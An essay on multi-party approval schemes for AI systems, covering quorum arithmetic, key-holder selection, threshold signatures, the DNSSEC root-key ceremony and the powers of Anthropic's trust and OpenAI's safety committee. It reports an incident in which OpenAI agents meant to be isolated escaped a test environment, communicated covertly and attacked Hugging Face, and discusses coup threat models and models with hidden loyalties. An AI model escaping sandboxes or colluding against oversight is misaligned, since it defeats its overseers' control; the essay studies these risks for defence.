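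Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, so it did not rule on kill switches as such. Still, a government that reacts this way to a supplier without a kill switch is unlikely to buy from one that can use a kill switch without anyone else's approval.

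The US Air Force partly addresses this problem for its missiles by letting several launch centers together override a center that tries to block an authorized launch, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. An AI company could similarly let any key holder pause a system for a day or two but require a second key holder's approval to keep it stopped. For a system that carries an army's communications or defends against incoming fire, even a short pause could do great harm, so any pause should probably require two approvals.

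### How many approvals

When a quorum of *k* out of *n* key holders must approve an action, *k* corrupt holders can wrongly approve one, and *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block one by refusing or being absent. As with the missile crews, raising *k* makes wrongful approval less likely and blocking more likely.

To see how the two trade off, suppose that each key holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning that he would approve an improper request, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a proper request arrives. Suppose also that the key holders are independent. If *p* is the chance that one of them is corrupt, the chance of wrongful approval is the chance that at least *k* are:

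P(wrongful approval) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. Under a 2-of-3 rule, for example, there are three possible pairs of corrupt holders, each with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95. Adding the chance that all three are corrupt gives a total of about 0.73%. The formula for lock-out is the same, except that *p* becomes 10% and the sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1.

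| Quorum | Wrongful approval, independent holders | Lock-out, independent holders | Wrongful approval with a 2% chance that one superior controls everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 6.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% | 2.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.013% | 27% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 2.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 0.27% | 2.0% |

All the inputs are illustrative, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages. Requiring everyone's approval protects well against corruption, but with three holders it blocks more than a quarter of proper requests. Spare holders help a great deal. A 3-of-5 rule makes both wrongful approval and lock-out less likely than a 2-of-3 rule does, but it requires finding two more suitable people. Compared with 3-of-3, a 3-of-5 rule makes wrongful approval about nine times as likely and lock-out about thirty times less likely.

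Lock-out also varies in seriousness. A training run starts a day late if a key holder is on a plane, but the delay may be permanent if she has lost the only copy of a key. Corrupt key holders can refuse proper requests, perhaps to extract a favor. If they always refused, the chance of lock-out under the 3-of-5 rule would rise from 0.86% to about 2.4%.

The same arithmetic applies to stopping. If any one of five key holders can stop a system, the chance that none is available is one in 100,000, but there is a 23% chance that at least one is corrupt and could stop it for bad reasons. If stopping takes two of the five, the chance that enough are corrupt to stop it falls to 2.3%, and the chance that too few are available is still only about one in 2,000. One key holder seems enough to stop a training run, where a wrongful stop does little harm, but requiring two looks better for a system that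 a hospital or an army depends on.

### When key holders fail together

The last column of the table no longer treats the key holders as independent. It includes a 2% chance that one superior controls them all because he can fire or blackmail them. Wrongful approval under the 3-of-5 rule then rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the superior, so adding key holders barely helps. Going from five to seven lowers the figure only to 2.0%, while keeping the same five people and halving the chance of common control lowers it to 1.1%.

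So a designer's extra time is usually better spent on who could control the key holders than on how many there are. A superior is only one thing that could compromise several of them at once. Forethought worries that one project's AI might design most military systems and reuse the same software, in which case a few flaws could compromise most of them. Key holders who all approve requests on the same model of phone, through the same login service, have a similar weakness. The login service could also go down, and a 2% chance of that would raise the chance of lock-out under the 3-of-5 rule from 0.86% to 2.8%.

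Shared advice is a less obvious reason that several approvers might fail together. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. Plotters hack it and have it tell all of them at the same moment that a coup already has broad support. Similarly, five key holders who asked the same model whether a training run was safe could all make the same mistake, even if they had no other ties to one another.

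### The cryptologists' lost key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) was unable to decrypt the result of its own election. Members voted online from October 17 to November 16 to elect three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to read the result. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude to work out the result or read individual votes. Then one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his private key. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), the association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that it was now technically impossible to obtain the result.

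The association held the election again from November 21 to December 20 and lowered the requirement to two of three trustees. heise online's *WTF* reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and that the association would introduce a clearly defined procedure for handling keys. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had warned the year before that trustees in such elections rarely clearly understand their responsibilities. A professional cryptographer lost a key, which suggests that a 10% chance of unavailability may not be very pessimistic, although a single case is weak evidence about the rate.

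The new rule would let any two trustees collude, which the old one was supposed to prevent. A reader of Schneier's blog raised this concern, and another proposed three out of five, which would still have required three people to collude and would have tolerated the loss of two keys. The table supports that proposal, if the association could find five trustees as careful and independent as the original three.

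The mistake delayed the association by only about a month because members could vote again. An AI company might not recover so easily. If it encrypted its only copy of a model's weights and needed every key holder to decrypt it, losing one key would make the weights unrecoverable, and training them may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Losing a key that only signs approvals is less serious, because the company can issue the same person a new one if the remaining holders have the power to authorize it. Spare key holders therefore matter more when a quorum protects something irreplaceable than when it only gives permission.

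### Weighted votes and compulsory classes

Key holders need not have equal votes. A scheme could give a developer more votes than an auditor, for example because the developer bears the losses from a refusal. But vote counts can be a poor measure of power. Suppose that a developer and a government have 49 votes each, an auditor has two, and an act needs 51. Any two of the three can approve it, so the auditor has as much power as the others, and the rule is effectively 2-of-3. Suppose instead that three agencies have three votes each, the auditor has one, and an act needs six. Any two agencies can approve it, but one agency and the auditor cannot, so the auditor's vote never makes a difference. To check a weighted scheme, a designer should list the groups that can approve an act and the groups that can block it.

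An attacker could also try to change the key holders' weights. Cryptographers are working on signature schemes whose weights can change during use, and a list of papers from IACR (2026) includes one by Sunghyeon Jo on the security of such changes. In an AI company, shifting votes from one key holder to another would change the authorization rules, just as appointing a new key holder would, and should need the same approvals.

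Compulsory classes address common control more directly. The rule names groups and requires approval from each of them, for example two company officials and one outsider. Forethought's judicial veto over military orders has this form, as did the controls on the Thor missile, which required both a British and an American officer. *Resourced Authority* similarly includes "anti-capture quorums" for contested deployment decisions.

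Suppose again that there are five key holders, three officials and two outsiders, and that the 2% risk is of one executive controlling all three officials. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, he needs no one else, so the chance of wrongful approval is still 2.1%. If the rule requires at least two officials and one outsider, he also needs a corrupt outsider, and the chance falls to about 0.26%, an eighth of what it was. Lock-out rises from 0.86% to 3.8%, mostly because the act now fails whenever two of the three officials are away. It also fails when both outsiders are away, but that happens only 1% of the time. With only one outsider, wrongful approval would fall further, to 0.14%, but lock-out would reach 12.5%. As with the cryptologists' three trustees, one person's absence would then be enough to block the act.

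These figures assume that the executive has no hold over the outsiders, which depends on who chooses and pays them.

### A sample scheme

A company and the government that oversees it might sort the acts into tiers like these. Only the last two rows involve armed forces or the rules themselves. The numbers are a starting point for debate.

| Tier | Act | Approvals to start | Approvals to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
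| 0 | Small experiment on a weak model | None, but the company logs it | Any supervisor |
| 1 | Changing a system prompt, training data or a data filter | 2 people from different teams | 1 |
| 2 | Running a top model without safeguards, or giving one user over 1% of the company's compute | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| 3 | Starting a large training run or deploying a new model | 2 of 3 officials and 1 of 2 outsiders | 1 for two days, then 2 |
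| 3 | Copying weights to a new location | 2 of 3 officials and 1 of 2 outsiders | 1, but only before the copy leaves |
| 4 | Ordering a large armed AI force into action | 2 of 3 senior officials and 1 of 2 judges | 1 to call off an attack, 2 to ground the force |
| 4 | Changing the key holders, quorums or tiers | 2 of 3 officials and 2 of 3 outsiders, after 30 days' notice | The old rules stand until the change takes effect |

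The row for changing the rules includes a third outsider as a spare because, if there were only two and both had to approve, one lost key would leave nobody able to appoint a replacement. The notice period gives other people time to object, and few legitimate rule changes are too urgent to wait a month. The judges in the row for armed forces are the most doubtful entry, because a country under attack may not have time to find a judge.

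Tiered approval rules give people a reason to keep requests just below a threshold. Someone who wants 5% of the company's compute could have six colleagues each request a little under 1%, and a researcher could remove a model's safeguards through a series of small fine-tuning jobs. The company should therefore add up requests that serve the same person or project. Thresholds also go out of date, particularly those for training compute.

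Somebody also has to decide which tier a request belongs to. A requester who makes that decision will be tempted to describe a large training run as a series of experiments. A safer rule would let any key holder move a request up a tier. Permanently moving a type of act down a tier would count as a change to the rules and need the approvals in the last row.

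## Choosing who holds the keys

Five tests help to judge whether a key holder could restrain a chief executive or a head of state:

1. The leader does not appoint, pay or dismiss the key holder.
2. The key holder knows enough to judge a request.
3. The key holder has reasons to refuse bad requests and none to refuse good ones.
4. The leader would find it hard to threaten or bribe the key holder.
5. If the seat falls vacant, the leader cannot fill it with a loyalist.

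Hardly anyone passes all five, because people who understand a training run usually work for an AI company or hope to. A scheme can partly make up for this by requiring approval from people with different weaknesses, since a threat that works on an engineer probably won't work on a judge.

### Control by appointment

A leader who can replace key holders does not have to persuade them. On October 20, 1973, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Cox had subpoenaed tapes of Nixon's conversations and would not drop the demand. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Robert Bork, the third-ranking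 official at the Justice Department, then became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox that evening, so the two refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours.

Suppose that nine out of ten possible replacements would refuse an improper order. A leader who picked them at random would have to try ten on average to find one who would comply. If each attempt took an hour, he could finish within a day. If new key holders could not sign anything for their first 30 days, the same search would take about ten months. But leaders do not pick at random, and one who knows whom to choose needs only one replacement and waits 30 days. The delay therefore works much better if somebody else makes the appointment.

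Fixed terms help because a key holder can refuse without immediately losing the job. If five key holders serve staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, so a leader who filled every vacancy would not control three seats until the third year. However, fixed terms protect key holders only if they are enforced. A Justice Department regulation had allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties". A federal judge ruled his dismissal illegal in November 1973, but Cox did not return. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several federal commissions despite laws that allowed removal only for cause, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the members sued. An AI system has an advantage here because its designers can make it reject a replacement's signature until the delay has passed.

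The number of approvals required should also stay the same when a seat is empty. If the rule requires a majority of sitting members, a leader who dismisses two opponents from a group of five needs only two approvals instead of three. For similar reasons, acting officials should not be able to sign.

Public anger over Cox's dismissal forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. A stronger regulation barred the president from dismissing Jaworski without the agreement of eight congressional leaders from both parties. Jaworski took the case for the tapes to the Supreme Court and won, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. The stronger rule probably helped protect Jaworski, though by then another dismissal might have led to impeachment anyway. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had also helped by refusing publicly. Inside an AI company, a refusal might go unnoticed, so the system should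 notify the other key holders whenever one of them refuses or loses the post.

### Comparing the candidates

The table gives rough judgments for a case in which the leader is the chief executive of an AI company.

| Candidate | Free of the executive's control | Informed | Sound motives | Hard to coerce | Executive cannot fill the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
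| Boards and trusts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Outside auditors | No, if the company hires them | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Regulators | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Courts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislators of opposing parties | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Rival companies | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allied states | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
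| Rival states | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Employees know the most about a training run, but they are also the easiest people for an executive to dismiss or ignore. In 2026, some of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Staff had raised security concerns months earlier while executives called for faster testing, according to a New York Times report recounted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

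Staff are powerful when they act together, but they may side with the executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many owned stakes in the company that they expected to sell soon. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A board can have the legal power to stop an executive and still lose if staff and investors support him. Trustees who own no shares have less reason to give in, but they can also lose if everyone else threatens to leave.

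Outside auditors can have the right skills, but the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the following year. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm's objectivity is doubtful if it helped design the controls it now tests, and that customers may mistake a favorable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she gains from demand for accredited auditors, but the conflict she describes is real. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry.

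A company can't dismiss its regulators, but some of them may hope to work for it later. Regulators may also refuse requests too often, because the public blames them more for allowing an accident than for delaying a benefit. Federal judges are harder to influence because they serve for life. But a judge decides whether an act is legal, and a reckless training run may be legal. Judges also struggle to assess technical claims when they hear only one side. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it received more than 33,000 applications and rejected about a dozen, although it had the government change others.

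Legislators from opposing parties are unlikely to obey the same leader, which is why the rule protecting Jaworski relied on them. But either party could hold up a sensible request to win a concession on something else.

Rival companies understand the technology better than any other outsiders. When the White House announced its AI accord, President Trump said that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But a company gains from refusing a competitor's good request, and two companies could agree to approve each other's bad ones. Rivals may not be very independent either. Google competes with Anthropic and also owns shares in it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the White House, Nvidia's chief executive described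 the developers as "moving together as one", which would make them poor checks on one another.

States are like companies in this respect. An ally can be a good key holder, as Britain was for the Thor missiles, if it does not depend too heavily on the other state's protection. A rival state is harder to pressure but would gladly block a useful military system, so it is a suitable key holder only for acts that both sides want to restrict.

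Citizens chosen by lot have no career to protect, and a fresh draw for each request makes it hard to bribe them in advance. American grand juries are already chosen by lot. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and at least 12 must agree before the government can prosecute someone for a serious crime. They rarely refuse, since they hear mainly from the prosecutor, but in August 2025 one in Washington declined to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. Prosecutors then charged him with a lesser offense that needed no grand jury, and a trial jury acquitted him. Ordinary citizens may be good at recognizing an outrageous request, but they would be much worse at finding a hidden loyalty in training data. If they needed security clearances, the government could also screen out people it disliked.

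The table changes considerably if the leader is a head of state. Regulators become almost as dependent on the leader as employees are, because the leader may appoint and dismiss them. An outsider who can restrain a company may therefore be unable to restrain a president. Courts, opposing legislators and citizens keep most of their independence, and an AI company that supplies the government becomes a possible key holder.

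### AI systems as key holders

An AI system could also hold a key. Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, so such a system could read all the code behind a request and still answer quickly. Nobody could coerce it by threatening its family. But whoever trains the system in effect appoints it, and could replace it by retraining it. If a company's own model holds a key, the company's chief executive may well control that key.

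Using several copies of one model as approvers adds very little protection. The copies have the same weights, so they share the same blind spots and any secret loyalty, and a misleading request that gets past one will probably get past the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, five independent people who each approve 5% of improper requests would let only about 0.12% through, but five copies of a model with the same error rate would let through close to 5%. Random variation in the copies' answers might lower that figure a little, but an attacker could exploit the same variation by asking again. Different instructions could make one copy look for fraud and another for security flaws, but they would not remove a loyalty in the weights.

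AI systems may also cooperate when their operators expect them to work separately. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that in the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. These agents were not key holders, but a designer should not assume that separate sandboxes make approvals independent.

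Models from different companies would be better, although they learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. The safest arrangement is probably to require an AI system's approval in addition to a full human quorum, so that the AI could block a request but could not replace a human approver. That should not make wrongful approval more likely, unless the people become careless because they expect the AI to catch everything.

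### What existing bodies can block

As of December 2026, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot do so directly, and neither can the auditors promised under the White House accord. None has a clearly stated power to stop a training run.

Anthropic's trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a planned stock market listing, explains that this share generally carries no vote on other stockholder matters. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing also denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain key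 actions, but this right does not let the trustees block them. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to order management to stop, or replace enough directors to get a board that would. They might win a long dispute this way, but the process is poorly suited to stopping a release planned for the next day.

The trustees have little financial reason to approve a bad request. When Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined them, Anthropic stated that trustees are paid but hold no equity and do not share in profits. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026), which limits the chief executive's influence over the choice but does not remove it. In October one of the five seats was empty, and Lichtenberg lists Bernanke's colleagues as the head of a global health organization, a national security expert and a physicist.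 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

A bigger weakness is that other people may be able to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" available to a supermajority of investors. Under the planned listing, one share belonging to the seven founders would carry 50.1% of general votes, and employees would get shares with votes on limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust is supposed to check, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that employees might well support them. The founders' share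 would lapse after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their holding company, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and appoints its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In these decisions, members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits.

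The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested two delays to models, and that its requests for more information had caused others. He reported no pushback. It is less certain whether the committee could stop a training run. Its remit includes model development, which could cover training, but the memorandum does not mention training runs. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

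That gap matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a veto over their release would have come too late. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the committee had known about the earlier security failures. The group also found no evidence that the committee, which consists of part-time board members, had dedicated staff.

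The people who approve OpenAI's actions are nearly the same people who run the company's board. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board alone. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a commitment to have at least two such directors by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Meanwhile, OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. However, the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors, which would give an elected official outside the company some time to object.

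The accord's auditors are the weakest of these checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 to assess their safeguards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance. The published commitments do not require companies to wait for the auditors or the committee before starting a training run or releasing a model. Desai adds that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

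### A committee that seizes power

A committee that holds all the keys could misuse them. If any three of five people can send an armed AI force into action, three conspirators are enough for a coup. Forethought raises this danger for committees that interpret the rules AI systems follow. If military AI systems refuse unlawful orders, and a committee decides what is lawful when the rules are unclear, a corrupt committee could authorize a coup by declaring it lawful, without anyone changing the software.

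It seems unwise to rely on key holders' distrust of one another to prevent a conspiracy, especially if they have served together for years. Three conspirators may be harder to recruit than one, since every approach to a colleague risks exposure. Each also has reason to fear betrayal if, as Forethought expects, AI would let a new ruler discard even his closest allies. But the three could remove that fear by changing the authorization rule so that every order needed all of their signatures. None could then discard the others, and they might share power more safely than the leaders of past coups could.

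A better safeguard is to let the committee approve or refuse other people's requests but never give orders itself. A coup would then need both a corrupt quorum and the cooperation of the officials who give orders. The AI systems should also keep refusing clearly illegal orders, however many people have signed them. Different people should approve military orders and the retraining of the models that carry them out. Otherwise, the same group could have those refusals trained away before approving an illegal order.

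The effect of requiring several approvals also depends on what power existed before. If a chief executive can already use a model without safeguards, requiring three approvals limits that power, but if nobody can make a system help with a coup, creating a committee that could authorize it adds a danger. It is therefore better not to create a general power to override every safeguard, even one that requires five signatures.

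### The democratic objection

Vetoes can also let unelected people block what voters chose. Knight-Boyle made this objection to letting appointed officials stop a president's nuclear order, and it is stronger for ordinary policy. For example, a government elected on a promise to use AI to collect unpaid taxes should not need five auditors to agree with that policy.

The objection is weaker inside a company, because nobody elected the chief executive either. Still, a trust whose members help choose their own successors is not especially democratic, and those members have no obvious right to decide which risks the public should take. A legislature could give such a veto a better democratic basis by creating it in law, listing the acts it covers and keeping the right to repeal it after a delay. The list should be short and limited to acts that could do irreversible harm or keep voters from changing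 their government.

Legislators from opposing parties have a better democratic claim than trustees or auditors to hold a key for orders to a large armed AI force. The legislators know less about AI, and they may withhold approval for party advantage. But politicians sometimes vote against their party's leader in an emergency. When South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law in December 2024, all 190 members present voted in favor, including 18 from the president's party.

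## Splitting keys and models among several holders

If a company's software only counts approvals, whoever administers the software can skip the count. A stronger arrangement uses a cryptographic key that exists only in pieces, so no one can decrypt a file or sign an order until enough holders have used theirs.

### Sharing a secret number

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of secret sharing, which splits a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, but any group smaller than *k* learns nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point.

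Suppose that the secret is 7, and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. A dealer picks a random slope, in this case 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The secret is the value at x = 0. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10, holder 2 receives f(2) = 13 and holder 3 receives f(3) = 16.

To recover the secret, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by two numbers that depend only on who is taking part. These multipliers are 3/2 for holder 1 and −1/2 for holder 3. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves 1. The multipliers therefore become 27, which leaves 10, and −9, which is the same as 8. The holders then compute

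10·10 + 8·16 = 228 = 13·17 + 7

and the remainder is the secret, 7.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. The slope would be 10 if the secret were 0, and 9 if it were 1. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret. This requires modular arithmetic, because with ordinary positive whole numbers a share of 10 would reveal that the secret was less than 10.

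The dealer uses a parabola instead of a line for a quorum of three, and a curve of degree *k* − 1 for a quorum of *k*. Real keys are numbers of about 77 digits, so the modulus must be at least that large.

Shamir's method protects a key only until somebody uses it. If holders 1 and 3 combine their shares on a laptop, whoever controls the laptop learns the key and no longer needs the holders. The dealer also knows the key from the start. A holder can also cheat by submitting a false share. If holder 3 submits 15 instead of 16, the calculation gives the wrong secret, 16, but holder 3 knows the size of the error and can work out the true secret. Later schemes let holders check one another's shares.

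### Using a key without rebuilding it

A threshold signature avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into the signature the whole key would have produced.

Continuing the example, suppose the signature on a message is the message multiplied by the secret. For the message 5, that is 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves 1. Holder 1 computes 5 × 10 × 10 = 500, which leaves 7. Holder 3 computes 5 × 8 × 16 = 640, which leaves 11. The parts add up to 18, which also leaves 1, so the holders have produced the signature without anyone calculating the secret. This toy signature is useless because anyone could divide it by 5 and find the key. Some real schemes do much the same addition with points on an elliptic curve, where the equivalent of that division would take impossibly long.

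Joint key generation removes the dealer. Each holder picks a random line and sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds the points they receive to the matching point on their own line. If the three lines are 2 + x, 4 + 5x and 1 + 14x, holder 1 gets 3 + 9 + 15 = 27, which leaves 10 after dividing by 17. This is the same share as before because the three lines add up to 7 + 3x modulo 17, but no single person ever knew the secret, 7.

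The holders can also refresh their shares without changing the key. They jointly generate a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 5x, and add its values to their shares, which become 15, 6 and 14. Any two of these still give the key, 7. But a thief who stole holder 1's old share and later holder 3's new one would calculate 10·10 + 8·14 = 212, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 7. Refreshing helps only if the holders delete the old shares.

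Published standards cover only part of this. An international standard from 2017, ISO/IEC 19592-2, includes Shamir's scheme. For signatures, the main reference is FROST, which the Internet Research Task Force published in June 2024 as RFC 9591, an informational document rather than an internet standard. It specifies how holders sign together, but covers key generation only in an appendix that uses a trusted dealer. In 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, was still drafting a call for candidate threshold schemes. A designer who wants holders to generate keys jointly and refresh their shares therefore has to rely on research papers and software libraries.

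A FROST signature looks like an ordinary one, which is convenient for a device that can store only one public key, but it doesn't show which holders signed. If an auditor may later need to know who approved a training run, three separate signatures seem better than one joint signature, and checking them takes almost no computation.

### The internet's root key

The root key of the domain name system's security extension, DNSSEC, has been under split control since 2010. DNSSEC lets a computer that looks up a domain name check a signature on the answer. Each signing key depends on another above it, in a chain that ends at the single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet coordinating body ICANN, manages the root key as part of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

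The DNS root key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without releasing it. The modules are kept at two sites, in Virginia and California, each with seven cryptographic officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module. The officers' quorum only activates the module, which contains the whole key, so this is not a threshold signature.

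Officers cannot be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which maintains the root zone and holds the lesser keys that the root key signs. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers and seven holders of recovery shares, who come from 17 countries. They volunteer and IANA considers their applications, so they do not fully pass the test that the organization they check should not appoint them, but few could lose a career by refusing.

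The smartcards that activate the module are kept in safe deposit boxes at the site, and each officer brings the physical key to a box, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Two staff members open two safes, one holding the officers' credentials and the other holding the modules. Officers therefore need the staff to reach the cards, and the staff should not be able to use the cards without the officers. The policy sets the PIN of every card to 11223344, which offers as little protection as the code of eight zeros did for the Minuteman missiles. Because the policy is public, nobody should mistake the PIN for a safeguard.

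An administrator performs most of the ceremony from a script, and a witness records any departure from it. When these two enter the safe room, a second administrator and a second witness stay in the ceremony room so that nobody is alone in either. An outside auditor and a representative of Verisign also attend. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the minimum is about 13 people, and IANA tries to bring a fourth officer in case one of the three cannot take part.

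IANA uses secret sharing only for disaster recovery. It keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and rebuilding the key that decrypts them takes five of the seven recovery shares. Each holder must prove once a year that their share is still in safekeeping. This higher quorum makes it harder to misuse a stolen backup, but losing three shares would make the backups unreadable.

The latest ceremony took place in Culpeper, Virginia, on November 12, 2026, to sign the keys for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) offers a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the computer logs and a copy of the operating system, so outsiders can check whether the ceremony followed the script. IANA (2026) also reports that sixteen consecutive audits of the root key have found no exceptions.

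The officers cannot reliably block use of the key by refusing to attend ceremonies. Each signature lasts at most 21 days, and a normal ceremony can prepare signatures for no more than 180 days ahead, so without further ceremonies DNSSEC would eventually stop working. But IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe deposit boxes, on film, if officers are unavailable and time is running out. Staff could drill open a refusing officer's box in the same way. The quorum makes secret misuse of the key very difficult, but it would not stop an operator willing to break in openly.

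Replacing the root key is slow. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that staff generated the current key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. It took over on October 11, 2026, in the second such change since 2010. Four days later, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned but that it was looking into reports that some systems were affected. The old key is due to be revoked on January 11, 2027. Most of the delay gives computers around the world time to install the new public key before they depend on it. Replacing a key could be similarly slow for chips that check signatures on training runs, if manufacturers built one public key into them.

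The ceremony's task is also easier than an AI company's approvals. Participants sign a short, predictable list of keys about four times a year, and everyone present can follow the script.

### Encrypting stored weights

An AI company could encrypt a model's weights with a random key and split that key among five people, any three of whom could rebuild it. A thief who stole only the encrypted file would get nothing useful. Splitting the weights themselves would be wasteful because, in Shamir's scheme, each share is as large as the secret. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so five shares would take up about ten.

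Splitting a key or model among several holders works well for models that nobody is running, such as backups, retired models and models the company considers too dangerous to release. The quorum should allow for lost shares, since even a cryptologist has lost his share of an election key.

A model in use is much harder to protect. The company has to decrypt the weights to run it, and they stay in ordinary memory on many servers for as long as it runs. An administrator who controls those servers can copy the weights. Threshold decryption, in which the holders decrypt a file without rebuilding the key, does not help, because the result is still a readable file. Servers also restart at all hours. A company that had to call three people each time would probably leave the key on a server, which would leave the holders with very little control.

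### Dividing the model itself

Another idea is to split the model so that nobody has all of it, even while it runs. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party a different part of a neural network. One party might hold the first layers and another the rest. The first party runs the input through its layers and passes the intermediate numbers to the second, which finishes the calculation. Either can stop the model by refusing to take part. Splitting slows the model only a little, because the parties exchange only intermediate results and do no cryptography.

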